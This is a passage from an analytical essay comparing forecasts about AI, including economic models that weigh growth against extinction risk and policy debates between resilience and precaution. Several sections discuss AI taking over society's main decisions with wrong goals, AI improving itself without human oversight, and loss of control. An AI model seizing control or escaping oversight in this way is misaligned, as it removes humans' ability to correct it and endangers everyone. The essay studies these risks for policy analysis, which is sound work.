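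The growth forecasts do conflict, because they cover the same quantity over the same years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, while others expect 15 percent growth by the mid-2030s. One person can give some probability to each forecast, but averaging the two produces a poor one. An 80 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth average to 5 percent, a rate that neither side predicts. A finance ministry that planned for 5 percent would be wrong in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, says it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*.

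The framings are easier to combine by applying them to different periods than by averaging them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), written jointly by the two sides, sets out such a sequence. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from the outside world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates between 2030 and 2035. A reader can therefore accept the general-purpose technology framing for now, take the other two seriously for the period after strong AGI, and stay unsure when that period will begin.

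The conflict over control has narrowed since the Hugging Face attack, which led Narayanan and Kapoor to take the dangers of development and testing more seriously. Someone can now follow their advice about products and still fear that a company will lose control of a model it never meant to sell. But nobody can consistently believe both that control will be easy at every stage and that a loss of control is likely.

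Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that superintelligence is an incoherent idea must also give up the fear of a superintelligent takeover, but can still fear Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse, which does not require an especially powerful system. According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider extrapolating from recent progress to a rogue superintelligence less realistic and less productive than the *AI 2027* team does. These are separate objections, because an official could think a takeover unrealistic as a forecast and still find it productive to rehearse for one.

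### Three lenses and five tests

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes looking at AI in three ways at once. It resembles nuclear technology in its risks, because some failures would be irreversible, and the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work and productivity. It also continues fifty years of computing, after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. Makrehchi asks "Where are we on both curves?" rather than which description is right. One curve is steady progress that institutions can absorb, and the other is a sudden break, or singularity, that they cannot.

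Makrehchi's lenses fit together easily because they leave out the claim that is hardest to reconcile, a rapid and lasting break in growth. The Industrial Revolution lens describes a general-purpose technology that makes firms reorganise, which is consistent with the history of computing. The paper associates the break in growth with the singularity, which it contrasts with normal progress. The lenses show that a general-purpose technology can carry a risk of catastrophe, but not that slow diffusion and explosive growth are compatible.

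Makrehchi also proposes five tests to track which curve AI is following.

| Test | Sign of steady progress | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends keep predicting AI's performance | The trends fail abruptly in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People still oversee how AI systems improve | AI systems materially improve themselves without oversight |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
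| Resources | Computing power, energy and data remain limits | Those limits disappear |
| Absorption | Labour markets, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The tests are much less useful for telling the three framings apart. A smooth trend counts as steady progress however steep it is, so an economic transformation could pass the forecasting test. All five tests could look normal until an unlikely catastrophe happened. The governance test bears most directly on existential risk, but it depends on knowing the rate at which agents cause harm, which nobody outside the AI companies can yet estimate. The absorption test comes closest to separating a transformation from an ordinary general-purpose technology, but to settle a disagreement it would need a threshold, such as a given fall in labour's share of income within five years.

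### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, who worked with Aghion on the equations for explosive growth, puts growth and extinction into one model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He reasonably argues for combining them because the AI that could raise living standards enormously is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity.

In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

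*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent existential risk each year, the expected loss of life is worth 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is worth 12 percent and society should stop at once.

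As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. With a 1 percent yearly risk, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown to 55 times its starting level and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total risk is 4 percent.

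Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. The largest acceptable risk is

*δ*\* = 1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI if people survive)

If γ is 2, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and a year of unlimited consumption is worth only 7. The total for all future years, with later ones counting less, is 325 for 2 percent growth without AI and 341.7 for 10 percent growth with it. The acceptable risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent. If γ is barely above 1, the value of extra consumption falls much more slowly as consumption grows. The totals become about 350 and 538, and the acceptable risk rises to 35 percent.

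The table gives Jones's results, with a column added for a smaller gain in growth, which follows from the same formula.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 3% | Growth rises to 10% | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6.5% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People who expect AI to resemble electricity should accept less risk from it than people who expect it to transform the economy, because they expect to gain less. Halving the death rate makes a large difference to how much risk is acceptable, because a longer life, unlike extra consumption, does not lose value as people get richer. In Jones's example, this halving raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

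### A tree with four branches

Growiec and Prettner start from transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They ask whether it will arrive (with probability *p*₁), whether it will then take over the main decisions in society (*p*₂), and whether its goals will be wrong from the start (*p*₃). Even if they are right at first, the AI may be unable to correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄). The probability of catastrophe is

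*p*(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Someone who gives each of the four a 50 percent chance gets a 50 percent chance of ordinary growth, 25 percent of faster growth without an explosion, 6 percent of safe abundance and 19 percent of catastrophe. All three framings appear on this tree, so a person can give weight to each without contradiction.

The tree assumes a close link between transformation and danger. In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth can explode only after AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down, and they expect a takeover to be irreversible. This irreversibility is doubtful, because people can delegate decisions without losing the power to take them back. A company's board, for example, lets managers run the business but can dismiss them. If people could keep that kind of authority over AI, they might get much of the growth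 at much lower risk.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which a takeover could end badly. The AI's goals might not include human welfare at all. It might pursue a version of human welfare that omits something essential, such as fresh water, or one that includes something lethal, such as an irresistible drug. It might let dangers build up as the economy grows, which could also lead to gradual disempowerment. Or it might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

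The baseline assumes that γ is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30 percent, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. Under these assumptions, society should accept a single, immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, AI would be worth having only if people survived for at least 196 years. If the danger kept rising with consumption, society should never build AI.

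Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, since current spending is close to zero percent of output. The sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds because the economy would be growing by 30 percent a year, which would return people to today's consumption within about seven years. However, the 87.5 percent figure is the most people would pay to remove the risk completely, and nobody knows how to do that. The calculation supports spending much more on research that works, but it doesn't show how much of today's research does.

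### What the answers depend on

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", yet the choice between them decides whether society should use AI for 40 years or not at all. His second model instead calculates the highest acceptable risk, which must still be compared with an estimate of the real risk. The 3 percent that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament would be acceptable for 10 percent growth if γ is 2 but not if it is 3. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below every figure in Jones's table but above Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28 percent. Both estimates allow for the chance that nobody builds such AI, so the risk if someone does build it would be higher.

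The value of life matters just as much. With γ at 2, Jones would accept a risk of 4.9 percent and Growiec and Prettner only about 0.001 percent, although they assume faster growth. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, based on standard estimates of what a life is worth. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at bare subsistence, and their published results imply that people now consume roughly 47,000 times that amount. That makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption in their baseline, or $17 million for Jones's average American. Replacing 430 with 6 and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe therefore depends heavily on their assumption about the value of life.

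Caring more about future people can raise or lower the acceptable existential risk. If AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives, caring more lowers the acceptable risk, to zero when people don't discount the future at all. If AI also halves the death rate, caring more raises the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's examples, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it rises from 30 percent to 91 percent.

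The second result follows from adding up everyone's years of life. If everyone lived twice as long, the total would double, so by this measure a 50 percent risk of extinction would be acceptable. Many people would reject that gamble because they do not think longer lives can make up for the end of humanity. Jones acknowledges that in his model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. People who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than his table allows.

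How much risk is worth taking for growth also differs from person to person. An extra dollar is worth more to poor people, so they have better reason than rich people to gamble on growth. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few politicians and company heads may make the choice, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

Neither model includes the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, though Jones says that waiting might be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to his model. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in its code, and in the corrected results, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

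### Resilience or precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for harm than restrict who can have advanced AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification they think it needs. They think export controls on chips are fairly modest but a licensing system for new models is not.

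They concede that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, since a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. But they argue against relying on keeping AI scarce. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the most advanced ones. A government that tried to keep AI scarce would have to restrict more and more research, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the policy. Society would then face the new capability suddenly and with few defences. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

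They would put the effort into rewards for people who report software flaws, using AI to test the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology. Their best evidence is that free tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and defenders have used these tools to make systems safer. But that record comes from attacks that people could survive and whose damage they could repair.

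The case for precaution rests on the possibility of irreparable harm. Growiec and Prettner share Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers would get no second chance with an AI system able to take over. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a technology with large benefits can be best if some of its harms are irreversible. The AI Futures Project also rejects waiting until a danger is immediate.

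If AI would save lives, delaying it would also lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching advanced AI today carries an 8 percent risk of extinction, that five years of safety research would cut this to 2 percent, and that the AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1 percent. During the five-year wait, about 2.5 percent of the population would die whom the AI would have saved, but the lower extinction risk would save an expected 6 percent. If the research cut the risk only from 3 percent to 2, waiting would lead to more expected deaths among people now alive than it prevented.

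Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that emergency powers over AI would become permanent. Their history of encryption is mildly reassuring, because courts and officials eventually lifted most of the American restrictions on it. A government can pursue both approaches, since auditing AI companies' laboratory work doesn't stop a hospital from improving its security. The approaches conflict when a restriction takes tools away from defenders, as safety filters did at Hugging Face.

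### Measures that both sides endorsed

The joint Asterisk essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of its contributors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft. They agreed on several policies:

- Developers and users should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Researchers should keep working on alignment, and also on controls that would hold if alignment failed.
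- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during training as well as afterwards. The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what AI companies are doing.
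- Governments should help useful AI spread through the economy, partly because defenders can learn to use it.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

Most of these measures would have little downside if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The call for audits during training also looks well judged, because the incidents of 2026 happened before release. But agreement has led to little action. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that the US federal government had done nothing concrete about transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers.

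The list also leaves open what a government should do if an auditor reported that AI research had started to outpace human understanding. *AI 2027* expects forms of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would be a strong reason to halt the research until someone had solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles in the outside world to slow such progress, so they would have much less reason to halt the research.
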